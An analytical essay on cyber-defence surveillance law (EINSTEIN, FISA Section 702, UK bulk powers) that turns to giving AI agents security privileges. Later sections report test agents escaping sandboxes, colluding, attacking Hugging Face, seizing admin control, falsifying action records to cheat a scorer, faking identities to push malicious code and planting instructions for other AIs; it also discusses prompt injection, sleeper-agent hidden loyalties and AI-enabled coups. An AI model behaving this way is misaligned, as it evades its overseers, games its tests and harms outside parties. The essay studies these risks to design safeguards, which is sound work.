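A signature is a pattern from a known attack, such as a server's address or a string of characters in a malicious file. Searching for signatures meant reading content, which raised a legal question that traffic records had not. In 2009 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the second stage was lawful if agencies warned employees that the government might monitor their traffic. Citizens who emailed an agency didn't see this warning, but the office reasoned that people who write to an employee can't control what the employee lets others see. Under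 the 2015 law, DHS could use what the system gathered only to protect information and computer systems from cyber threats.

In January 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that EINSTEIN had signatures for 29 of 489 known flaws, or about 6 percent, in five common programs, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office. EINSTEIN may still have caught attacks that used the other flaws, because a signature can recognize the software an intruder installs, regardless of which flaw the intruder used to get in. A more basic weakness was that EINSTEIN looked only for known patterns and not for departures from normal traffic.

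The intruders who tampered with SolarWinds' updates in 2020 used new code, and EINSTEIN raised no alarm, even though one of its stages read the content of traffic. A private security company, FireEye, discovered the intruders that December. CISA could then use the traffic records stored by EINSTEIN's least intrusive stage to look for agencies that had contacted the intruders' servers.

In May 2021 President Biden ordered civilian agencies to put detection software on individual machines and give CISA access to its data. In under twenty years, the government had gone from recording who contacted whom to collecting data from the machines themselves. The purpose was still cyber defense, but the rule limiting the data to that use now has to restrain people with much greater access.

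### How Section 702 came to serve cyber defense

EINSTEIN depends on somebody learning about an attack first, which they can do by reading the attackers' messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Once a year, a special surveillance court approves the kinds of intelligence the agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow. The agencies then choose targets and require American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages.

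Congress passed the law in 2008. It grew out of a secret counterterrorism program that President George W. Bush ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by staff of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agencies targeted about 350,000 foreigners in 2025. The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but they collect the messages that Americans exchange with targets.

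The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), argues that agencies have stretched a temporary counterterrorism power to cover drugs and cybersecurity. This mission creep is unusually open, since the 2008 law already covered foreign intelligence in general and Congress itself added drug trafficking in 2024. The court has approved four categories (foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and drugs). Cybersecurity still has no category of its own, but a hacker may fall under any of the four, so the yearly approval sets no separate limit on cyber defense.

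Cyber defense also gives the FBI a reason to search the collected messages for Americans. If it learns that a foreign group is attacking power companies, it can search for the companies' names and addresses, then warn the victims. In the first half of 2021, the FBI ran about 3.2 million searches for "U.S. persons", a term that includes companies. Almost all came from one employee looking for possible victims of a Russian attempt to compromise critical infrastructure.

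### What the FBI's searches showed

Other searches were much harder to defend. According to Locke Step's opinion article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a surveillance court opinion released in 2023 counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. These included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the donor search terms were sufficiently connected to foreign influence.

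The total somewhat overstates the number of unjustified searches. If an employee searches for 50 phone numbers together and two have no justification, the Justice Department counts all 50 searches as improper. But the donor search is close to the political abuse that the oversight board thought unlikely in 2014. The board called the program a "relatively poor vehicle" for monitoring activists, because agencies could not collect all of an American's messages.

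The FBI began changing its rules in 2021, and Congress wrote most of the changes into law in April 2024.

| Year | FBI search terms for Americans | Search terms used by three other agencies | Main change at the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 | Prior approval for politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | About 3,800 | Written reason before every search |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | Prior approval and an audit of every search |
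| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | More uses of a filtering tool counted as searches |

The FBI's years run from December through November, and the other agencies (the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center) count slightly differently. The Record noted that the FBI did not explain the increase in 2025 when it reported the figure to Congress.

An earlier change, in mid-2021, made FBI searches exclude Section 702 messages by default. Previously, employees had to opt out of searching them. Searches of these messages fell by 93 percent between the first and second halves of the year, but much of the drop came from the end of the huge search for Russia's victims, so nobody can say how much the new default contributed.

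The 90 percent fall in 2024 coincided with mandatory approval. The Justice Department suggested that paperwork, frequent audits and fear of discipline had discouraged searches, including some that agents should have run. It had also heard that some agents were reading through the messages by hand, which could expose more Americans' messages than a narrow search would.

In the year after the 2024 law, auditors found that 98.66 percent of recorded searches followed the rules. At the volume of 2025, the other 1.34 percent would be about 100 improper searches a year. But the count left out uses of a filter that had been in the FBI's main storage system since 2014. An agent who searched for a foreign hacker and found 5,000 messages could then choose one American from a menu and see only that person's messages, without giving a reason or asking for approval. Justice Department staff noticed the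 filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. The FBI switched it off in February 2025, then rebuilt it to record each use as a search.

PCLOB thinks the privacy risk is probably minimal, because the filter almost always showed messages that the first search had already found. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, calls the practice a systematic violation. The Center has the better argument about the rule, which requires a reason for singling out an American even if the first search has already found the messages. Nobody can now count how often agents used the filter.

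The problem may have extended beyond the FBI. A secret March 2026 ruling found that the CIA and the NSA had also used filters to run unlogged searches, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13. It had published neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and the Justice Department was appealing.

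### The government's case

Information from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. In the second half of that fiscal year, it contributed to 95 percent of the FBI's technical reports on cyber threats that drew on raw intelligence. It revealed, for instance, that Chinese hackers were trying to break into an American transportation hub, and the FBI warned the operators. In 2023 the FBI stopped a man who had picked out infrastructure to attack, less than a month after identifying him and searching the collected messages for him. PCLOB concludes that the program makes the country safer.

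These percentages show how often agencies use the data, but not what they would have missed without it. The agencies also chose the examples, and most of the details are secret. Most critics accept spying on foreign hackers, so the transportation case doesn't help settle whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the data for an American. The 2023 case is more relevant, but to show that warrants would be dangerous, the government would have to explain why a judge could not have approved the search in time, or why an emergency exception would not have been enough.

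### After the expiry date

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress postponed the date by ten days. Congress later postponed it again, until June 12. The House then rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed. Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence, so the immediate dispute had little to do with searches.

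Collection continued despite the lapse because the court had approved another year of it in March, and the law allows an approved year to run to its end, in this case March 17, 2027. Companies must still hand over messages, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (Banner and Backbone) reports that the new director, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he worried that companies might start refusing to comply.

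By early December, Congress had not renewed the law. Intelligence chiefs had asked for a renewal, and some supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants. The House had passed a renewal through April 2029, with criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but the Senate had voted 52 to 47 against considering it.

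The oversight board is in worse condition than the law because it lacks a quorum. It needs three of its five members to conduct official business and has had only one, Beth Williams, since President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025. Its staff could publish the 2026 report because the board had approved the project a month before the removals, but no quorum voted on the contents. In 2023 the board voted three to two to recommend requiring the surveillance court's approval for searches about Americans, with Williams in the minority. The new report warns that the FBI may now search too little, which Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) calls a notable emphasis for a body that has usually focused on misuse. The warning may be correct, but readers can't know whether a full board would have agreed.

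Two of the dismissed members sued. In November 2026 their lawyer told a federal appeals court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). If the president can dismiss the members at will, the board can't reliably restrain him.

### Britain's review and the European judgment

Britain examined the need for bulk collection more directly. In 2016, while Parliament was debating a new surveillance law, David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, studied four bulk powers: intercepting messages, acquiring records of communications, hacking equipment and keeping large sets of personal data. His team read secret files on about 60 cases and considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results. Anderson found a proven case for three of the powers and a distinct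 but unproven case for bulk hacking. Comparing alternatives is a better test of need than counting how many reports use the data, though the public still had to trust his reading of the files. He was not asked to judge the safeguards.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's bulk interception of communications in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021). Campaigners and journalists had sued after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed British and American surveillance programs in 2013. The court accepted that a state may intercept messages in bulk, but required safeguards that grow stricter as the state gets closer to reading a particular person's messages.

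| Stage | Main safeguards the court required |
|---|---|
| Intercepting and briefly storing messages | A body independent of the government approves the purpose and knows which communication routes the agency will tap |
| Searching them automatically | The approval covers the categories of search terms, and someone separately approves each term linked to an identifiable person |
| Reading the results | Analysts have a documented need, with extra protection for journalists' confidential material |
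| Keeping, using or sharing the results | Time limits, deletion rules and checks on how foreign recipients protect the data |

The court also required an independent supervisor at every stage and an independent body to hear complaints afterward. Britain already had both, and the judges thought well of them. They still found that the old law violated the right to privacy, because this oversight could not make up for three gaps in the law: a minister alone approved the warrants, applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and terms linked to individuals needed no separate approval.

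Britain had by then replaced the law with the 2016 act, under which a judicial commissioner must also approve each bulk warrant. Britain seems to have no series comparable to the FBI's yearly counts, so the effect on analysts is harder to see.

### Which limits changed behavior

Requiring approval before a search is the limit best supported by evidence. From 2019 to 2021, the Justice Department found tens of thousands of improper FBI batch searches, in which an employee searches for many names or numbers together. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring a lawyer to approve every batch. Reviewers have found only a few improper batch searches since then. A drop in the number of searches can't explain the improvement, because batch searches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025.

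Requiring approval works poorly if investigators have to recognize when they need it. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. By September 2023 the FBI had never requested one, although the government had reported a handful of cases that required it. A system that withheld the results until someone entered the approval would have prevented the FBI from reading them without an order, if it classified the searches correctly.

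Who approves a search also matters. FBI searches concerning politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organizations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, although searches about politicians and journalists need permission from the bureau's deputy director. The FBI suggested that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules were reasons for the increase, but had not studied it. An approver inside the bureau can catch careless searches but is less likely to stop one that its leaders want. This is a good reason to require outside approval at the start, as the European court does.

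A broad purpose limit did little by itself. The FBI was already allowed to search only for foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime when it ran the 278,000 improper searches. The 2024 law more specifically banned searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. The government has reported no violations since, but searches for Americans under those exceptions rose to 1,081 in 2025. The FBI attributes part of the growth to its duty to disclose evidence in court cases. A designer of such limits should count searches made under the exceptions as well as violations.

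Retention limits reduce what an intruder or a future government could find, but nothing published shows that they make analysts more careful. They can also delete records that defenders need. SolarWinds customers began receiving the malicious updates in March 2020, but the updates weren't discovered until December. If CISA had kept traffic records for only six months, it would have lost the earliest signs of contact.

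Logs deter misuse only if they record all relevant activity. Use of the FBI's filter went unlogged for ten years because its designers did not classify it as a search. A safer design would have the database itself record every message it displays, whichever tool requested it. Inspectors would still need to visit, since the filter was discovered during a visit.

Auditors also need enough time. The FBI had seven internal auditors, so each would have reviewed about 20 searches for Americans a week in 2025. At the 2022 volume, each would have had to review about 330 a week. Prior approval helped make a full audit possible by reducing the number of searches. Even so, the Justice Department's inspector general found the audit office understaffed, according to IBTimes UK.

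Expiry dates have forced Congress to revisit the law. When it renewed the law in 2018, it required separate rules for searches, and in 2024 it required approval and audits. The FBI had already adopted many of the 2024 reforms, after criticism from the court and with a renewal vote approaching. But a renewal can also expand a program, as one did by adding drug trafficking. An expiry date is also much weaker if collection can continue for nine months afterward and the latest critical ruling is still secret when Congress votes. A legislature could make the court's approval end on the same day as the law and require the government to publish any ruling on violations at least a month before the vote.

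## Giving AI agents access to security systems

Governments now want AI agents to do much of the routine work of defending networks. Rules about searching people's messages work partly because investigators dislike paperwork and fear discipline, and neither motive would restrain an AI agent. Designers therefore have to decide how much an agent may read and change, and how much damage it could do before somebody stopped it.

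### Plans in Britain and the United States

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, announced a project called Cyber Shield on July 7, 2026. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* quotes the agency calling it "a national scale, sovereign defense capability". "Red" agents would search government networks and critical infrastructure for weaknesses, and "blue" agents would defend them.

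*NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a plan that mixes local and central control. Individual organizations would control their own agents, which would share information with one another. But the NCSC also wants to scan critical internet addresses across the country and automatically block known malicious domains and networks at national scale. Someone who took over the blocking system could cut off a legitimate service nationwide, even if every hospital and power company kept control of its own agents.

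Cyber Shield is at an early stage. The NCSC is looking for partners and concedes that the project "faces significant delivery challenges". It plans to start with government and critical infrastructure. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* reports that agents would first identify weaknesses and later repair them automatically. A British government team is already testing advanced AI models in its own cyber defense, according to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

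The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military, has a similar goal. Brian Hermann, its acquisition executive for cyber, said at a conference that he would like to automate 75 to 80 percent of a defensive cyber operator's daily work, MeriTalk reports. He wants to move staff to harder problems, not cut their numbers. People would at first approve each response rule the AI proposed, but later some rules would take effect without waiting for approval. Hermann said the military was not yet ready to let AI make such decisions at scale, partly because an adversary might poison or hijack it.

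DISA is also combining security data that it used to keep in separate parts of the agency. This should help an AI find patterns, but it would also let anyone who took control of the AI steal more data.

### The case for letting agents act

Some attacks now move faster than people can respond. In a case that Microsoft described in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent went from searching public code for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that a security team could meet a five-minute target for responding to the alarm and still find that the information had been taken. The security company Palo Alto Networks investigated an intrusion in which AI reduced about two weeks of work to less than ten hours, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

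These are individual cases, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicize alarming ones. But the NCSC also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, most of which exploited familiar weaknesses.

Automation also helps with the volume of alerts. Suppose a security operations center receives 2,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If agents handled 80 percent of the alerts, the rest would take about 13 shifts.

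Besides responding faster, defenders can limit what each account may read, which gives no agent any new power. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical software vendor whose account is allowed to read one customer's engineering drawings but requests another customer's. The system that stores the drawings can refuse the request immediately, whether the vendor made a mistake or an intruder stole its password. These limits do not help if the intruder takes only files that the vendor is allowed to read, so defenders still need a way to notice unusual behavior within the rules.

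### Four conditions for capture

An AI agent could capture the defense system it operates under these conditions:

1. It pursues a harmful goal, or somebody manipulates it.
2. It holds broad privileges or can obtain them.
3. It acts before people can respond.
4. It runs as many similar copies.

Capture requires the first two, and the other two affect how far the damage spreads and how hard it is to stop. The goal could be as ordinary as closing as many alerts as possible, without any wish to do harm.

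Manipulation is a particular problem in security work because agents have to read attackers' emails and files. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them. If a hundred agents run on the same model, one hidden instruction might work on them all. A developer could also make a model secretly loyal to a particular person.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

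In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet, but the agents could fetch software from a shared internal server, and many used the same credential to do so. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

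METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, used the server to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production "workers" that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

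The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and many noted in their written reasoning that doing so was outside their task. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had diverted some of them from their assigned goals. An outsider who could post such messages might have done the same.

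The agents began with few privileges and gained more by using previously unknown software flaws and passwords that other people had left exposed online. On July 19, agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research computing. This was the closest the incident came to capture, because agents took over some of the equipment meant to contain them.

**Response time.** Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If they were spread over three days, that is about four a minute. But OpenAI had much longer than that to respond:

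- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it could continue.
- On July 5, after the server had failed under the load, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and repaired the flaws they knew about.
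- On July 7, the tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- On July 19 and 20, OpenAI investigated another alarm and made the connection.

In June, staff saw the problem and let the test continue, so a faster analyst would not have helped much. A rule that stopped the test whenever agents left their sandbox would have worked better, because nobody on call would have had to judge how serious the problem was.

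Agents with the same task formed teams, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Auditors in a defense center would depend on similar records, so software outside the agents' control should write them.

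METR's counts are approximate. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published report. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Later that month, agents also attacked outsiders during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models between July 25 and 28. In 10 of those runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

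In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Another agent left instructions and account details that agents in later runs found and used. Agents also tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow, the kind of manipulation a security agent would have to resist.

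AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour, though the runs had begun three days earlier. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Anthropic's own figures are much lower. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization, or one for every 47,000 runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how the models responded. The oldest recognized that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned that everything was a simulation after all. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

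The two rates are not directly comparable. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and, as Pinsent Masons notes, did not explicitly tell them what they must not do there. Anthropic's tests were supposed to be sealed, so most agents presumably could not reach a real target. Neither rate can be used to predict how often an agent with a defender's instructions and normal safeguards would misbehave.

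### Why these incidents are not captures of a national defense

The agents in these incidents were taking tests of their ability to attack, with safeguards reduced or removed. None was running a national defense system or had authority to command other organizations' equipment. The OpenAI agents did not keep control after staff shut down the tests and rebuilt the affected systems.

The incidents are better evidence for the separate conditions. They show that agents can pursue a narrow goal by breaking into other people's systems, obtain privileges nobody gave them, and cooperate with other copies of themselves. An agent working in a defense center would be given some of those privileges to do its job.

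Normal safeguards may make such behavior much rarer. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, though the company ran this comparison itself, after the incident. Even a large reduction may still leave a problem when agents handle many tasks. Suppose safeguards cut an agent's rate of misbehavior from one task in 100 to one in 10,000. A center that gave agents 50,000 tasks a day would still average five incidents a day.

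### Can ordinary security controls manage the risk?

Several security experts interviewed or quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think established methods can largely control these risks. Matt Hartman, a former official at CISA, recommends monitoring agents, restricting their permissions and detecting abnormal behavior. He accepts that this will somewhat reduce speed and capability. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, rejected a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin objected that the chief executive had not explained how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

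Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argues that the most capable models cannot copy themselves to computers outside their operators' control because they need machines that exist almost only in data centers. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that nobody can shut down, but it is less relevant to a defense center, where an agent could do harm without escaping. The center's operator already pays for the agent's computers and has connected them to the networks that the agent would misuse.

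The Hugging Face incident partly supports the experts. A shared credential, exposed passwords and an alarm that nobody acted on are familiar mistakes, and ordinary access controls did block some of the agents' requests inside Hugging Face. But OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new tests and closed known flaws on July 5 and 6, and agents found another way through the same server within days. OpenAI concluded that the basic methods remain vital, but that an operator needs several independent controls because any one of them may fail. A center should therefore assume that an agent will sometimes get past its first restriction, and limit what it can do next.

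### Four levels of privilege

An operator can give an agent much of the access it needs without letting it command every site.

| Level | What it adds to defense | What a captured agent could do | Effect on misuse by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Searches records faster than analysts can | Leak secrets or leave evidence out of its answers | Officials can search more data with fewer staff |
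| Recommend | Suggests a response for a person to carry out | Persuade staff to ignore an attack or block a legitimate service | Staff can still refuse |
| Act at one site | Stops a fast attack there without waiting | Disable accounts and disconnect machines at that site | Local managers can switch the agent off |
| Act everywhere | Stops the same attack at every site at once | Disrupt every site | One order reaches every site, with few people able to object |

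Letting an agent read data is safer than letting it act, but an agent that can read everything and reach the internet could leak every site's secrets. The operator should block any outside connections the agent doesn't need. The agent's recommendations are safe only if the people receiving them can check the evidence themselves.

Limiting each agent to one site keeps most of the benefit of a fast response. If an attack on a hospital takes five minutes, an agent at the hospital can disconnect the affected machine and warn other sites, whose agents can then decide what to do. Letting an agent act at every site is worth the risk mainly when a threat spreads between sites faster than they can act on a warning. Even then, a simple program that follows preset rules can often respond instead, as CSE's automatic blocking does.

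Dividing the work among agents can also help. At a conference in October 2026, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal recommended giving each agent only the privileges it needs for its part of a job (MeriTalk, 2026). For example, one agent might read alerts from every site while a separate agent at each site disconnects machines. The Hugging Face attack shows the weakness of this arrangement, because agents that find a way to communicate can combine their knowledge and access.

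### A cap on the number of machines

Suppose a misaligned or hijacked agent starts isolating healthy computers from the network at 50 a minute, and staff take 30 minutes to stop it. It will have isolated 1,500 computers. If the network had blocked it from isolating more than 100 without a person's approval, it would have reached that limit in two minutes, and the other 1,400 would have stayed connected.

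The cap matters even more when detection is slow. OpenAI took about 11 days to discover what its agents had been doing after they regained internet access on July 8. Without the cap of 100 machines, an agent isolating 50 a minute could isolate nearly 584,000 in about eight days, as many as CSE had sensors on in 2019–20.

A cap on how many machines an agent can isolate must apply to all copies of the agent combined, because 20 copies with a cap of 100 each could isolate 2,000 machines. If the cap reset every night, an agent could isolate 1,500 machines in 15 days, so a person should review the first 100 isolations before anyone renews the allowance. The network equipment should enforce the cap, because an agent that gained control of its own software could remove a limit stored there.

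A cap can also hinder a good agent. If malicious software has infected 300 machines and the cap is 100, the agent has to leave 200 connected until someone approves more. If approval takes ten minutes and infections double in that time, those 200 become 400. A cap that counts every machine equally would also let an agent disconnect the hundred most important ones without exceeding it. An operator could instead set a higher cap for office laptops, which are easy to reconnect, and a much lower one for servers that run an emergency department.

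### Identities, permissions and approval fatigue

*Back to the Future*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2026, warns against letting agents use employees' passwords and recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it. If an analyst's account disconnects 1,500 machines, investigators need to know whether she or her agent did it. Separate accounts let them tell, and also let them suspend the agent without locking out the analyst.

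NIST also recommends permissions that cover a narrow task and expire quickly. An agent investigating one laptop might receive access to that laptop for 15 minutes, after which a stolen credential would be useless. This protection fails if an agent can issue its own permissions. On July 19, OpenAI agents in a new test found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. Microsoft had a signing key stolen in 2023. The system that issues permissions therefore needs stronger protection than any single agent's account.

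People tire of approving an agent's actions one by one, which weakens approval as a safeguard. Attackers already exploit this kind of fatigue by sending an employee login requests until he accepts one to make them stop. NIST warns that an agent that constantly asks for permission can likewise train people to click "allow" without thinking. If an agent made 400 requests in an eight-hour shift, its supervisor would have 72 seconds for each and no time for anything else. Requiring approval only for rare, drastic commands leaves the supervisor time to examine the evidence.

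One way to reduce the number of requests is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. For a phishing email, the plan might let an agent search other mailboxes for copies, quarantine them and disable up to five accounts whose owners had entered their passwords on a fake page. NIST's original text mentions flight plans only as something AI companies are developing that can help with fatigue, although ITmedia reports that NIST called for systems that stop automatically when an agent leaves its plan. An automatic stop would be sensible, but it would not prevent harm from actions the plan allows. An agent allowed to disable five accounts could choose those of the five administrators able to switch it off, so the plan should exclude their accounts.

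American officials disagree about how closely people should supervise AI agents. At the October conference, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be involved. A security manager at the Agriculture Department replied that staff cuts made it difficult to involve someone at every step, and preferred agents that have few privileges and report back on their work. The second approach seems better for routine actions that are easy to reverse, because a supervisor who approves everything adds little safety. But that is a poor reason to remove people from decisions that could disconnect a hospital.

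MeriTalk reported that speakers at a December event wanted a "kill switch" for agents that behave abnormally. Appgate is developing one that would work automatically, though its technology chief suggested keeping people involved for vital systems, where a false alarm could cause a shutdown. An attacker might also trigger the switch to disable the defending agents before breaking in. Each site therefore needs basic protection that works without the agents, and staff who have practiced running it by hand.

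## Preventing a government or company from using the defense system to take power

An AI agent that never exceeds its instructions is still dangerous if the person instructing it wants to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters. The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, which is far more capable than the systems of 2025. A defense system would help plotters because it already has access to networks they would otherwise have to break into.

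### Staff who can refuse an order

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. The first risk factor Forethought identifies is AI that replaces these people and obeys one leader.

Suppose a president wants a national cyber center to block an opposition party's email and three newspapers in the week before an election. Today he would need analysts to add the addresses to the block list, engineers to test the change and managers to approve it. If the order needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that none of them does is about 12 percent. If AI agents replace all but three of them, that chance rises to 73 percent. Real colleagues influence one another, so fear could make them all comply, or one refusal could encourage others.

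A thousand agents would not replace the 17 missing people as a safeguard, because copies of one model with the same instructions would probably all make the same choice. This could be an advantage if developers trained the model to refuse unlawful orders, and Forethought expects people to press for that. But a leader has legitimate authority and an obvious interest in obedient AI, and a war or pandemic could provide an excuse for deploying it hastily. It is also hard to specify when an agent should refuse. An agent told that a newspaper's website is spreading malicious software might not be able to check whether that is true, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts might disagree about what is legal. Human staff face the same uncertainty, but they don't all make the same decision.

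Staff remain a check after a coup, since a new ruler needs people to keep the country running. AI workers could make strikes useless.

### AI with hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. In a defense center, it might do good work for years but ignore one person's intrusions, or lock out every other administrator when that person gave a signal.

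Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI had replaced the company's researchers. He could order his AI workforce to build the loyalty into the next generation of models without any human engineer knowing, and those models would pass it on to their successors until a version reached the military.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden goal without anyone noticing. It worries that this will get easier as AI takes over AI research and outside auditors use weaker AI than the company they are examining. Detection methods will also improve, so people trying to plant hidden goals would not necessarily stay ahead.

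### Objections to the coup scenario

More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely experienced even an attempt. Their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. People disagree about whether AI would change this.

Forethought expects armies to be cautious about giving AI control of weapons, but thinks competition with rival powers will hurry them. It adds that a coup need not involve the whole army, because some have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Armies would test the AI they buy, but a hidden loyalty could enter the developer's own systems long before any sale, and the developer might be the only company able to find it. Military systems might also share flaws if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, which would make hacking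 enough of them at once less implausible.

A leader strong enough to stage a coup might remove the safeguards first, and Forethought concedes that many safeguards could be removed this way. Its best reply is that some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. Other powerful people would also have reason to defend the safeguards, since they can't be sure who would end up in charge.

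These replies show that such a coup is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" based on scenarios that each require several things to go wrong. Fewer things would have to go wrong for someone to misuse a defense system. Coups often succeed by making resistance look hopeless, and a plotter who could block news sites and send false official alerts for one night might do that without robot soldiers.

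### Who gets the most capable AI

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that could help someone seize power. Rising costs, or a government decision to merge AI projects, could leave very few leading developers. Within each developer, security rules might keep the most dangerous abilities from ordinary employees while executives or senior officials demand an exemption. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress became ten times faster, a three-month delay would equal two and a half years of progress at today's speed.

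Publishing everything would solve this problem but would also give hacking tools to criminals and terrorists. Forethought recommends sharing hacking abilities first with several organizations that secure critical systems, while more than one party monitors their use, and then sharing them more widely.

In 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies access for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. OpenAI plans to widen access to its models' security abilities through a program called Daybreak. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), the White House had by mid-July imposed an export control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to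 limit the release of its latest model.

| Measure | Who decided | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Limited a model to partners that the company chose |
| Daybreak | OpenAI | Set terms for wider access to security abilities |
| Export control ban on Anthropic | The White House | Restricted the release of models by order |
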